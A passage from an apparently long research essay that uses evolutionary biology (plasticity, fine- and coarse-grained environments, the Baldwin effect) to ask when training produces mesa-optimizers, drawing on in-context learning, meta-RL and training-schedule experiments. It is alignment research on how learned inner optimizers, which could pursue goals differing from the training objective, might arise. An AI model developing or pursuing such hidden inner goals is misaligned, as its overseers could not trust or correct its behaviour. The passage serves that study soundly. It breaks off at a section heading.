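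They then made the Omniglot characters easier to learn by reducing their number from 1,623 to 100. It takes about 13,000 random draws on average to see each of 1,623 characters, but only about 520 to see each of 100. With the smaller set, networks began by relying on their weights, as the explanation based on learning difficulty predicts. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks, because the two versions differ only in the number of characters.

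The same networks later switched to relying on context, which the rule does not obviously predict. A given label changed only about once in 2,000 steps, while the prompt was wrong one time in 20. The networks may have switched because the training procedure steadily reduced the size of its updates, so that late in training the weights could not keep up with even these rare changes.

Ku and colleagues also ask whether early in-context learning could help a network acquire in-weights solutions later. The corresponding idea in biology is the Baldwin effect, in which learning lets animals survive in new conditions while selection gradually builds the learned behavior into their genes. In Mery and Kawecki's experiments with flies, the opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of an inherited preference for pineapple but slowed it for orange, which suggests that there may be no general answer.

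For mesa-optimization, this order of appearance means that testing a network for a flexible strategy partway through training does not show whether the finished network will use one. The network may lose a strategy it had or develop one later. In another example, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks often went back to memorizing with longer training.

### From unpredictability to task diversity

An image classifier that distinguishes a thousand kinds of animal has diverse training data but nothing to learn at the time of acting, because each image contains the information needed to label it and the right label for a zebra is the same in every episode. Kawecki's flies, by contrast, faced only two situations, one in which orange jelly was good and one in which pineapple jelly was good. They evolved better learning because neither their genes nor the smell of the jelly indicated which situation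 they were in.

Task diversity therefore has the effect that biologists ascribe to unpredictability only if the current input does not reveal the right response by itself and earlier experience in the same episode helps to reveal it. When both conditions hold, adding tasks lowers p. With k equally common tasks that all need different responses, a fixed response is right in only one of them, so p = 1/k. If experience indicates the right response 90% of the time, learning gains 40 percentage points over the best fixed response with two tasks and 89 with a hundred, so two tasks are enough for nearly half of the largest possible gain. More tasks can also lower q, because it takes more evidence to pick out one task from a hundred than one from two.

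Language often meets both conditions. A name may refer to a doctor in one novel and a dog in another, but it usually keeps its meaning within a novel. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) had already linked the emergence of in-context learning to data in which items came in bursts, many items were rare, and an item's meaning could vary between contexts. In terms of the rule, bursts raise q because a recent example is likely to be relevant again. Rare items lower p because there are few chances to store them in the weights, and varying meanings lower p because no stored meaning is always right.

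Ku and colleagues' experiments can't separate unpredictability from diversity, because a more volatile environment also produced more tasks. With α = 0, a network was given a new sine wave at each of 50,000 steps, and with α = 1 it was given the same wave throughout. Separating the two requires drawing each episode's task at random from a fixed pool. The task is then equally unpredictable from episode to episode whether the pool contains ten tasks or a million.

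Raventós, Paul and colleagues used such a design in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They trained transformers to infer linear relationships from examples and varied the number of relationships in the training pool. Below a threshold, the networks behaved as if every new problem came from the pool and used the examples to decide which one it was. They failed on relationships from outside the pool. Above the threshold, they handled new relationships about as well as a standard statistical method. Wurgaft and colleagues later found the same shift in experiments that also used fixed pools.

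Unpredictability was enough to make networks on both sides of the threshold use the prompt, but diversity determined whether they could do more with it than recognize a familiar task. This resembles the difference between plasticity and learning. Kawecki contrasts birds that start courting as the days lengthen, a response that selection built up over generations, with birds that learn to press a lever for food, though their ancestors never met one. A network that has memorized a small pool of tasks is closer to the courting birds, while one that can fit a new relationship is closer to the birds that learn to press a lever.

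So the biological theory supports part of the inference from varied tasks to flexible networks, if the tasks vary in the right way. But the experiments on both flies and networks tested learning, and none required comparing the consequences of several courses of action. The flies had to remember which flavor had been bitter. The Omniglot networks had to find a matching character and copy its label, and the sine-wave and linear-regression networks had to fit a curve or line to some points. The rule for when learning is advantageous would make the same prediction whatever algorithm the networks ran, because p and q measure only how often each source of information is right.

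## Change between generations and change between training updates

The rule q − c > p compares average success across many conditions, but natural selection acts only on how well individuals do in the conditions they actually meet. Biologists call an environment fine-grained if an individual meets many conditions in its life, and coarse-grained if it meets only one. Seasons are fine-grained for a bird that lives ten years and coarse-grained for a butterfly that hatches, breeds and dies within one summer.

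Grain depends on an organism's lifespan as well as its environment. In the soil mite experiment, food in the regular treatment followed a 28-day cycle, and Bond and colleagues report that these mites can mature anywhere from 4 to 50 days after hatching. A mite that matures quickly might experience only one food level before maturing, while a slow one would experience them all.

In a coarse-grained environment, selection can't favor flexibility directly. A butterfly that can develop only the summer form does as well in summer as one that can develop either, and better if flexibility uses resources. Flexibility helps only descendants that develop in another season. Yet many short-lived species have seasonal forms.

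### A simulation in which selection opposes plasticity

To find out how this could happen, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated a population of 1,000 asexual individuals. Each has a genotype of two numbers, a and b, and develops a trait P in response to a cue C:

P = a + bC

Biologists call this relation a reaction norm. The slope b measures plasticity, so an individual with b = 0 develops the same trait everywhere. The simulation had ten environmental states, each with its own cue and its own best trait value. The best value was always 6 − 2C, so a genotype with a = 6 and b = −2 fits all ten. Plasticity also lowered fitness, which depended on the score

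−|P − P*| − 0.1|b|

where P* is the best trait value in the current state.

Suppose C = 1 and the best value is 4. The flexible genotype (a = 6, b = −2) fits perfectly but scores −0.2 because of its slope. A fixed genotype (a = 4, b = 0) scores 0 and wins. If C changes to 2, the best value becomes 2. The flexible genotype still scores −0.2, but the fixed one now scores −2. The flexible genotype does much better on average, but in every state it loses to the fixed genotype that is best for that state.

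The parameter K is the number of generations each state lasts. When K is below 1, each individual meets 1/K states in its lifetime.

| K | Typical mutation size | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | The best slope, in under 3,000 generations |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | An average slope of zero, with new adaptation after every change |
| 1 | 0.01 | The best slope |
| 4,000 | 0.0001 | The best slope, but much more slowly |

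The first row is the fine-grained case, where flexible individuals beat fixed ones within a single generation. At K = 4,000, the population first evolved toward the new best trait after each change by altering both a and b, and its fit to past states also improved. Once it matched the current state, selection removed the slope, which carried a fitness penalty, and the fit to past states fell again. Rago and colleagues call this repeated readaptation "adaptive tracking". They calculated that plasticity would have given higher long-run fitness than tracking for every setting they used.

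The result at K = 1 is harder to explain, because each individual met only one state and plasticity always carried a fitness penalty. The usual explanation is lineage selection. If several gene variants persist through many changes of environment, the flexible ones can outcompete the others over the whole period. Rago and colleagues tested this by allowing only one genotype at a time. Each mutation either replaced it immediately or disappeared, so no two lineages could compete across environments. Plasticity still evolved at K = 1 and K = 0.1, and still failed to evolve at K = 40,000.

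They explain this using the machine-learning term "learning rate", which they define as the amount of genetic change a population accumulates in each new environment. A population with a low learning rate never has time to adapt fully to the current state and lose the slope, so it carries some plasticity into the next state, where selection improves that plasticity further. The last row of the table shows a test of this idea. The environment changed as rarely as in the second row, but smaller mutations slowed adaptation, and plasticity evolved.

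A simplified version with two states shows how the slope, b, builds up. The population starts with the fixed genotype that fits C = 1 (a = 4, b = 0) and always takes the shortest route to a genotype that fits the current state. When C becomes 2, that route leads to a = 3.6 and b = −0.8, because a change in b now has twice the effect of the same change in a. When C returns to 1, it leads to a = 4.2 and b = −0.2, so the slope loses most of its gain but not all. After another cycle the slope is −0.38, and every cycle covers a tenth of the remaining distance to −2. A long stay at C = 1 undoes this, because any genotype with a + b = 4 fits that state perfectly, and selection can move the population back to a = 4 and b = 0 without worsening the fit.

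This mechanism works only if plasticity has a cost or some other short-term disadvantage. Without one, populations in the model eventually reach the best slope whatever the learning rate. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that field and laboratory studies have found no cost of plasticity for the vast majority of traits, but they argue that unreliable cues would create an equivalent disadvantage. The model also makes flexibility easy, since one straight line fits every state exactly.

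### From generations to updates

To apply this to a network, treat each training update as a generation and each task as an environmental state. An update uses a batch of examples. If the batch contains equal numbers of examples from m tasks, the gradient is the average

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m

where g₁ is the gradient for the first task, and so on. In the two-state example, a batch with both states gives the fixed genotype an average score of −1 and the flexible one −0.2. Training therefore favors the flexible solution directly, as in the fine-grained case, and K is 1/m.

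Averaging produces flexibility only if the input helps to distinguish the tasks. If half the examples call for one response to an input and half for another, with nothing to tell them apart, the network's best response is a compromise between the two. Rago and colleagues describe the biological counterpart, an intermediate trait that does poorly in every environment.

If training instead presents tasks in blocks, the result depends on how far the weights move during each block. With step size η, K updates on task A followed by K updates on task B change the weights by

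−ηK(g_A + g_B)

plus terms of order (ηK)². When ηK is small, the extra terms hardly matter and the blocks have nearly the same effect as mixed batches. A thousand updates with a step size of 0.00001 move the weights about as far as one update with a step size of 0.01. When ηK is large, the network finishes adapting to A before it sees B, and its gradient on B starts from weights that A has specialized. Rago and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that learning from examples one at a time matches learning from the whole set only if the learning rate is low enough.

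| Training setup | Nearest value of K |
|---|---|
| Shuffled pretraining, with many tasks in each batch | Far below 1 |
| One task per update, with the task changing each time | 1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning, with a long block for each task | Hundreds or thousands |
| Continual learning on a stream of new tasks, without old data | Hundreds or thousands |
| Continual learning that mixes in stored examples of old tasks | Below 1 for tasks still in storage |

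The last row describes replay. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents practiced four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms showed signs of forgetting after switching tasks. The third, SAC, kept its earlier skills as long as its store of past experience held enough examples of them. Another remedy, which resembles small mutations, is to slow learning only on the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) did this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and their networks could then learn several Atari games one after another.

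K also depends on what counts as a task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions. One of their training schedules picked a function family at random for each update, then filled the batch with many different functions from that family. K is 1 if each family counts as a task, but far below 1 if each individual function does.

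### Experiments with blocks

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in four blocks: mathematics, searching for answers, online retail tasks and instruction following. They tested all four abilities after each block, with scores given as percentages.

| Test | Before | After math | After search | After retail | After instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
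| Math competition | 6.5 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Search | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Retail | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| Instruction following | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

Each ability peaked right after its own training block, as tracking predicts, but the amount of forgetting varied a lot. Search training barely affected mathematics, while retail training returned both mathematics and search almost to where they had started. Both the search and retail blocks began with supervised fine-tuning, which typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning did. The learning-rate explanation therefore fits the forgetting after retail training but doesn't explain why search training caused so little.

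Search scores rebounded after the last block, even though that block included no search training. Some of the old skill may have survived in the weights, whereas selection completely removed the slope in the simulation. But instruction training alone raised the original model's search score from 13.3 to 26.4, so much of the rebound may have been new learning.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested batch composition more directly in *Maco-RL*. They continued training a 27-billion-parameter model from the same starting point in two runs. In one, each update used 256 attempts at a single type of task, and the type alternated among four. In the other, each update divided the 256 attempts equally among all four types. The alternating run collapsed, and its reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25, while the mixed run stayed stable.

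These runs correspond to K = 1 and K = 0.25, and both values would have led to plasticity in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cause that the simulation lacks. The copy of the model that generated the attempts lagged behind the copy being trained, so an update on office tasks could rely on attempts generated before three updates on other tasks. The collapse may therefore be due more to this delay than to alternation itself.

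In ordinary pretraining, the difference between alternating tasks and mixing them is smaller. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared mixed batches with single-task batches, in fixed or random order, for language models with 750 million parameters. Mixed batches consistently gave better results on later tests, but no schedule was disastrous. The gradients of different tasks also rarely opposed each other, so adapting to one task does little harm to the rest, and the trade-off that drives Rago and colleagues' result is weak.

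Developers use both mixed and sequential training schedules. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports merging reasoning, agent and alignment training into one stage to avoid forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one domain at a time. It argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model generates its own attempts and so keeps practicing old behavior that still earns reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that abilities still drifted as the number of training environments grew, and adds a stage to rebalance them.

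Long blocks of training on one task don't always make a network forget another. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network in which adjustable gates control how much each set of weights contributes to the output. The gates learned faster than the weights, and a penalty kept the gates' values positive and limited their total. When two tasks alternated in blocks, each set of weights specialized in one task, and the gates learned to switch between them. With total training time held constant, longer blocks produced more specialization. A version without the faster gates and the penalty kept overwriting its weights.

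However, this network did not have plasticity in the biological sense, because it received no signal identifying the task and its gates changed by gradient descent after each switch. It still tracked the current task, but had become much faster at doing so.

### A criterion that changes

The traits natural selection favors keep changing, while a training objective usually stays fixed. When pollution darkened parts of England, selection began to favor dark peppered moths over light ones, and it reversed when the air became cleaner. Sometimes the population causes the change. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors, but once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy and selection acts against it.

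The size of this difference depends on the level of description. Selection favored reproductive success throughout the moths' history, and only the color that achieved it changed. Pretraining likewise uses one loss formula, although the output that lowers the loss differs between examples. Later stages of training can change the formula itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* first rewards a model for responses that people prefer, then for following instructions, then for correct answers to math and coding problems. It reports that forgetting can still occur when two rewards conflict sharply, as when one favors brevity and another favors detailed reasoning. A stable criterion makes training more like the fine-grained case, but it matters more for what goals a mesa-optimizer would have than for whether one appears.

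### General solutions without search

Shuffled training makes general solutions more likely than evolution in a coarse-grained environment does. If every update contains both tasks, the weights can't track the changes by adapting to one task and then readapting to the next.

Training's advantage over evolution is probably smallest for the animals most relevant to mesa-optimization. The candidates for planning are mammals and birds, many of which live for years and meet a wide range of conditions. Much of the variation they faced was already fine-grained, so selection could reward flexibility directly.

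A general solution also doesn't have to be a learned optimizer. The flexible genotype in Rago and colleagues' model fits all ten environments by calculating 6 − 2C, without comparing options or learning during its life. A network can handle many tasks by recognizing each one and using a stored response, as Raventós and colleagues' networks did when the training pool was small. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes the same shift away from memorized tasks as a pool of rarer tasks grows. Sampling was random at every pool size, so mixing can't explain the shift.

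Shuffling also does not reward every kind of flexibility. Rød and colleagues tested how well their transformers performed when the function changed partway through a prompt, and the networks trained on the two families in random order did worst. None of the training prompts had contained such a change, so the networks had no direct pressure to learn to handle one.

Mixing tasks during training might sometimes reduce the pressure toward search. When tasks come in long blocks, a network tends to lose the responses it stored for earlier tasks. Shuffled training revisits each task often enough to preserve those responses, so the network can more easily maintain a large collection of heuristics. If the network has enough capacity and the same limited set of tasks recurs, gradient descent may reach such a collection before any other general solution.

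## What in training corresponds to a lifetime

If each training update is a generation, as in the comparison with Rago and colleagues' simulation, then a network's lifetime is whatever it does between updates. This would be an episode in reinforcement learning and the processing of a context window in a language model. An evolved brain then corresponds to an algorithm that runs inside the trained network. Some critics of the evolutionary analogy instead match a lifetime to a whole training run. On that view, the brain's ability to learn corresponds to gradient descent, and the evolution of brains provides little evidence about what happens inside the network.

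| | What persists during it | What disappears at the end | Feedback during it | What the outer process changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's lifetime | Connections between neurons, which store memories and habits | Most of what the animal learned | Sensations, including rewards such as food | How common each gene variant is |
| Episode | Activations, the values a network computes as it runs | The activations | Observations, and rewards if the network receives them as input | Weights, after a batch of episodes |
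| Context window | Text, and activations computed from it | Both, when a new session starts | Messages from users, results from tools, and any later text that contradicts a prediction | Weights during training, and nothing after release |
| Training run | Weights | Usually nothing, since developers keep the finished weights | Loss or reward at every update | Architecture, data and learning algorithm for the next run |

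None of the candidates matches an animal's lifetime in every column. An animal loses most of what it has learned when it dies, much as a network loses its activations when an episode ends. But an animal learns by changing the connections between its neurons, and a network's weights, the nearest counterpart to those connections, stay fixed during an episode.

### Learning with fixed weights

The case for treating an episode as a lifetime comes from meta-learning, in which a slow process trains a system across many tasks so that it can learn each new one quickly. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on thousands of randomly generated problems. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and this one also received its previous action and reward as inputs. Some of the problems were bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses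 among slot-machine arms with unknown odds. Training changed the weights slowly over many problems, while on any single problem only the internal state changed.

On new bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 rewards on average. Random choice earned about 50, and the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related problem, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index. So this kind of network could represent a better learner than the one reinforcement learning had found.

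Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, froze a recurrent network's weights before testing it on new bandit problems. The network still tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, so the procedure that had trained it could not have been doing the learning. In a task where the odds were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the network learned faster during volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights.

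This looks a lot like evolution producing a brain. A slow process built a fast learner suited to its environment, and whatever the learner found out was lost at the end.

An episode in the ordinary sense may be too short to correspond to a lifetime. Duan and colleagues gave their network several episodes on each problem, a series they called a trial. They reset the network's internal state only between trials, so it carried over from one episode to the next within a trial. In one task, the network had to find a target in a maze that stayed the same throughout a trial. The best strategy was to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterward. If they had reset the state after every episode, the network could not have remembered the maze from one episode to the next.

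Training also has to credit early actions with the later rewards they make possible. Suppose an agent has three episodes and in each can choose a safe option worth 0.6 or an unfamiliar one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 and keeps the same value in all three. Trying the unfamiliar option is worth 0.5 on average in the first episode, so an agent trained to maximize reward in each episode separately should never try it. If training instead counts the total reward over all three episodes, trying the unfamiliar option first and then keeping the better one is worth 2.1 on average, compared with 1.8 for always choosing the safe option.

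*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes language agents that receive credit across a series of episodes, which encourages them to explore early and use what they find later. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent keeps the transcript of every earlier attempt at a task in its context window, and its weights do not change during testing. The best counterpart of a lifetime is arguably the longest stretch over which a network's state persists and training credits early behavior for later results. An animal's death ends both the persistence and the credit, apart from effects on its relatives, but developers can set the two separately for a network.

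A network may carry something quite simple through such a lifetime. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes an agent whose state was reset between episodes but who was told, from the second episode on, which task it faced. It learned and behaved much like an agent that had kept its state, which suggests that the state mainly carried a belief about the task's identity. So a network can pass the frozen-weights test by recognizing a task and applying a policy it already has, without searching for a new one.

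### Learning inside a lifetime

The brain theory that Wang and colleagues proposed complicates the comparison, because its slow process is dopamine-driven learning rather than evolution. Dopamine is a brain chemical that signals when rewards differ from expectations. As an animal experiences many related tasks, dopamine adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex and the regions linked to it. The activity of this network then becomes a second, faster learning system. Both processes happen within one lifetime, and an episode corresponds to a single task.

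The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes three nested scales of learning. Evolution supplies widely useful structure, such as the basis for understanding physical objects. Within a lifetime, an animal learns how a type of task works, such as finding its way around cities. It can then adapt quickly to a particular case, such as finding a restaurant in an unfamiliar city.

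An early experiment with monkeys shows the two faster scales. The researchers presented a new pair of objects every six trials, and only one object in each pair brought a reward. The best policy is to guess on the first trial, then stay with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys learned this policy only after many pairs. After that, they needed just one trial to learn which object in a new pair brought the reward.

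The monkey adapts on three timescales (evolution, earlier practice, and the current task), while a trained network adapts on only two, training and the episode. Gradient descent starts from random weights, so it has to produce both what the monkey inherited and what it learned from earlier practice. Calling an episode a lifetime treats all of training as evolution. The comparison can still be useful for asking when a slow process will favor a fast learner, but it is misleading about how much an animal learns before the current task.

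### A training run as one life

Pope's case against the evolutionary analogy treats the brain's learning rule, the process that changes connections between neurons, as the inner optimizer. Pope explicitly excludes the intelligence that results. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Pope argues that in most species, death then erases the results. Gradient descent instead changes the network itself, and each update builds on the earlier ones.

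To copy evolution's arrangement, developers would have to search over learning processes. They would start each learner from scratch, let it take billions of steps, use the result to make one change to the search, and then delete the learner. Pope thinks this would waste so much computation that no sensible developer would do it.

Even if reading each token (a word or part of a word) counted as a learning step, a million-token context would supply only a million steps, about 1,200 times fewer than Pope's estimate for a human generation. This gap is a good reason to doubt that in-context learning will outpace gradient descent as human learning outpaced genetic evolution. Some in-context learning could still involve search, since a mesa-optimizer doesn't need a billion steps.

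Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes that the genome corresponds to the code with which engineers train an agent. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the finished agent. Engineers have the role that evolution had. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities.)

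Byrnes compares evolution to an outer search over learning algorithms and argues that a search would be a poor way to design such an algorithm. Automated search works well for something like an image classifier, which runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture an enormous amount of visual detail. Learning algorithms are slow to run, and they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out. If each candidate needed months to build an understanding of the world, the search would get only a handful of results, which might be enough to adjust a few settings but not to design an algorithm from scratch.

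This argument applies to learners that start with no knowledge. A language model is different because training gives it both knowledge and some ability to learn from its context. Byrnes calls this case probably the weakest link in the argument. The main objection is that the more a network knows at the start of an episode, the less it gains by learning during the episode. For example, if training rewards a network for answering questions about a biology textbook that it can read during the episode, the network can either learn the biology as it reads or already know it. This problem was largely absent from evolution because a genome has little room for such knowledge, so an animal has to acquire it after birth.

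In the rule q − c > p, stored knowledge raises p, the success rate of the best fixed response. But however much biology a model has stored in its weights, it still needs its context to know what a user said two messages ago. Byrnes's argument therefore fits the division of labor that Ku and colleagues found between weights and context, and doesn't show that the incentive to learn will disappear.

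### Objections to the training-run view

Commenters on Byrnes's essay pointed out that gradient descent had already produced a learning algorithm. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could learn in context using a procedure nobody had written. Byrnes replied that this was the wrong kind of learning for AGI, partly because the context window was limited and the model couldn't keep building on what it learned. That may be a good answer about AGI, but in giving it Byrnes concedes that training can build a learner nobody designed, which is the point that matters for mesa-optimization.

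Another commenter cited an automated search that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method of improving predictions by comparing them with later ones. Byrnes answered that the search had filled in only one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, within a large body of code that people had written. This is a fair description of that search, but training spreads a large language model's in-context learning across the weights rather than confining it to one formula, and researchers have to investigate how it works.

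A commenter on Pope's essay suggested treating the AI industry as an outer optimizer. Companies start new training runs, and the field copies the methods that do best. The industry therefore takes one slow step for an enormous number of steps inside each run, as evolution does in Pope's description. This strengthens the match between a training run and a lifetime. But the outer process is very different from evolution, since engineers can read a paper about why a method works and change the next design accordingly.

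Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Pope's biology. Animals pass on some of what they have learned through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Kulveit points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's cortex. So much machinery for imitation suggests that an obvious way of transmitting knowledge had not gone unused before humans. Kulveit thinks the change with humans may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that runs across many brains and is faster than genetic evolution. Nobody understands what caused it well enough to say whether AI development has a counterpart.

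A reader defended a weaker version of Pope's claim, that other animals may pass on knowledge but don't improve on it from one generation to the next. This seems right for most species, and it preserves much of the argument about human progress.

The disagreement about culture matters little for mesa-optimization, though, because brains that learn evolved long before human culture. A slow process can therefore produce a fast learner without cumulative culture. Kulveit considers genes and brains a reasonably good metaphor for a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer, but rejects the same comparison for brains and culture.

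### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different readings of the same biological facts.

| In biology | If a context is a lifetime | If a training run is a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers choosing among training methods |
| A newborn's brain | A trained network with an empty context | An untrained network and its learning algorithm |
| What an adult has learned | The context and the activations computed from it | The trained weights |
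| Variation that favors learning | Tasks that differ between contexts | Datasets that differ between training runs |

If a context corresponds to a lifetime, biological theory predicts that training will produce in-context learners when the right response varies between contexts but stays regular within each one. Researchers can test for in-context learning by fixing the weights and checking whether performance improves within a context. A mesa-optimizer would be one such learner, but a network that only recognized tasks or fitted curves would also pass this test.

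If a training run is a lifetime, the same theory predicts that developers who face many kinds of data will adopt general learning methods. They have done so, training transformers by gradient descent on text, images and sound. But this prediction is about what people build, and it would be true whether or not the resulting networks contained any search.

Biology would still have some bearing on the network under this view, because a trained network would correspond to an educated adult, and adults plan. The relevant evidence would come from child development, in particular whether children come to plan because a general learning process finds it useful or because genes specify much of the machinery for planning. If genes are mostly responsible, the nearest counterpart in AI would be TreeQN, whose designers built the search into its architecture. Evidence about which habitats favored larger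 or more flexible brains would be of very little use.

For the question of whether a base optimizer will produce a learner, I think a lifetime corresponds better to a single context than to the whole training run. The rule for when learning is advantageous applies where an outer process scores the results of learning, information is useful within a bounded period, and the next period inherits only a limited amount of it. Contexts in training meet these conditions, even though gradient descent also resembles learning in the brain. Treating the whole training run as the lifetime is more useful for questions about how much a system knows or how quickly its abilities grow, which Pope and Byrnes were mostly arguing about.

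### Pretraining as part evolution, part education

Several AI researchers place pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, somewhere between evolution and education. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn more. His example of what evolution supplies is a newborn zebra's ability to run after its mother within minutes.

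Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the weights with knowledge and builds circuits that carry out procedures such as in-context learning. He suspects that the knowledge hinders the model and would like to remove some of it, leaving a "cognitive core". This resembles Byrnes's worry about the textbook, since a model that remembers less has to work more things out.

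Karpathy also compared the context window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago. Patel quantified the difference for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for every token of training data but about 320 kilobytes of activations for every token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This comparison measures storage, so it exaggerates how much the model learns from context. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of new information, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes comes from combining that token with the surrounding text and information already in the weights.

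Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar account in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026). He placed human adaptation on a scale from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. On this scale, pretraining and reinforcement learning fall between evolution and learning on the spot, and in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning. He put pretraining partway toward evolution because models start with random weights and need trillions of tokens, far more than any person hears or reads. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that pretraining "tries to play the role of both" evolution and childhood, but with big differences. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but seems to understand what they know more deeply.

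These accounts fit Wang's three scales better than either of the simpler views, and they show why the amount of data a model needs can't settle the question. Pretraining looks like evolution because it learns slowly, over trillions of tokens, but most of what the model learns from them may be knowledge, and evolution provides little of that. Only the procedures that run in context correspond to an evolved ability to learn, and these interviews don't establish how much of the network they make up or how much of what they do is search. Karpathy was wary of comparisons with animals, and described language models as "ghosts" that imitate people.

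### Long reasoning, saved notes and changing weights

Language models now often work through a problem in a long reasoning trace before answering. In the usual way of training them, as Sutskever described it, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it receives no learning signal until that solution is graded. This makes a context closer to a lifetime than it is in ordinary pretraining, which corrects the model at every token, because an animal can also make many choices before selection acts on the result.

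A reader commenting on Pope's essay asked whether long traces had made evolution a decent analogy after all. Another replied that training can use the contents of a trace, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. As Karpathy described it, training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the wrong turns. A trick the model discovers in one trace can therefore become part of its weights, as if chicks could hatch knowing which berries their mother had found poisonous.

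Long traces resemble a lifetime more closely than short ones do, in both length and feedback. But training also passes successful steps on to later traces, which has no genetic counterpart and favors stored heuristics. Exploring within a trace therefore stays useful mainly for problems that each need a different discovery.

A system that saves notes to a file can read them in later sessions, so some of what it learned survives the end of a context. If training scores each session separately, the model has no reason to write notes that help only later, just as the agent in the three-episode example had no reason to try the unfamiliar option. If training instead rewards the model for notes that help in later sessions, the lifetime extends over all the sessions involved. When many copies of a model read the same file, the notes start to resemble culture, although the copies share the same weights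 and so have less to teach one another than two animals with different experiences.

Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after release, would change the comparison most. Amodei said in February 2026 that deployed agents still ran on fixed weights. Karpathy compares the missing step to sleep. During the day a person builds up something like a context window, and at night the brain seems to move part of it into more permanent storage. He suggests that a model could do the same by changing a small set of weights specific to each user.

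Such a system would have something like all three of Wang's scales. The shared weights would be its inheritance, the user-specific weights would hold what it learned over its lifetime, and the context would handle the current task. Pretraining would select for good lifetime learners only if it scored the model after its user-specific weights had changed. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning scores a network this way, by searching for starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. Wang notes a proposed link between this method and the Baldwin effect. But Pope cites later work that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner learning, which suggests that most of the performance came from the starting weights.

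The origin of the rule for changing the weights would also matter. Byrnes expects engineers to write the rule and leave it running, so the system's long-term learning would be the base optimizer continuing after release. A commenter expected that training would eventually shape how a network updates its own weights. Only in the second case would the network have a learned counterpart to the brain's learning rule, and the learned rule still might not involve any search.

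## How long a lifetime must be for learning to pay

In the rule q − c > p, the loss from learning (c) is a fixed amount, but much of that loss is usually time. An animal eats worse while it tries unfamiliar foods, and has to make up the loss in the rest of its life. The same trade-off applies to a network within an episode, or across a series of episodes if its state carries over.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out this trade-off for a very simple task and then trained networks on it. The task is a two-armed bandit with a lifetime of T pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other pays varying amounts with mean μ, which is fixed within a lifetime. Each lifetime has a new μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp, so σp measures how much the tasks differ. Individual payments vary around μ with standard deviation σl. The larger σl is,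 the longer it takes to find out which arm is better.

The uncertain arm is worse on average, so an agent can use the heuristic of never touching it, which earns exactly 0.

### The best amount of exploration

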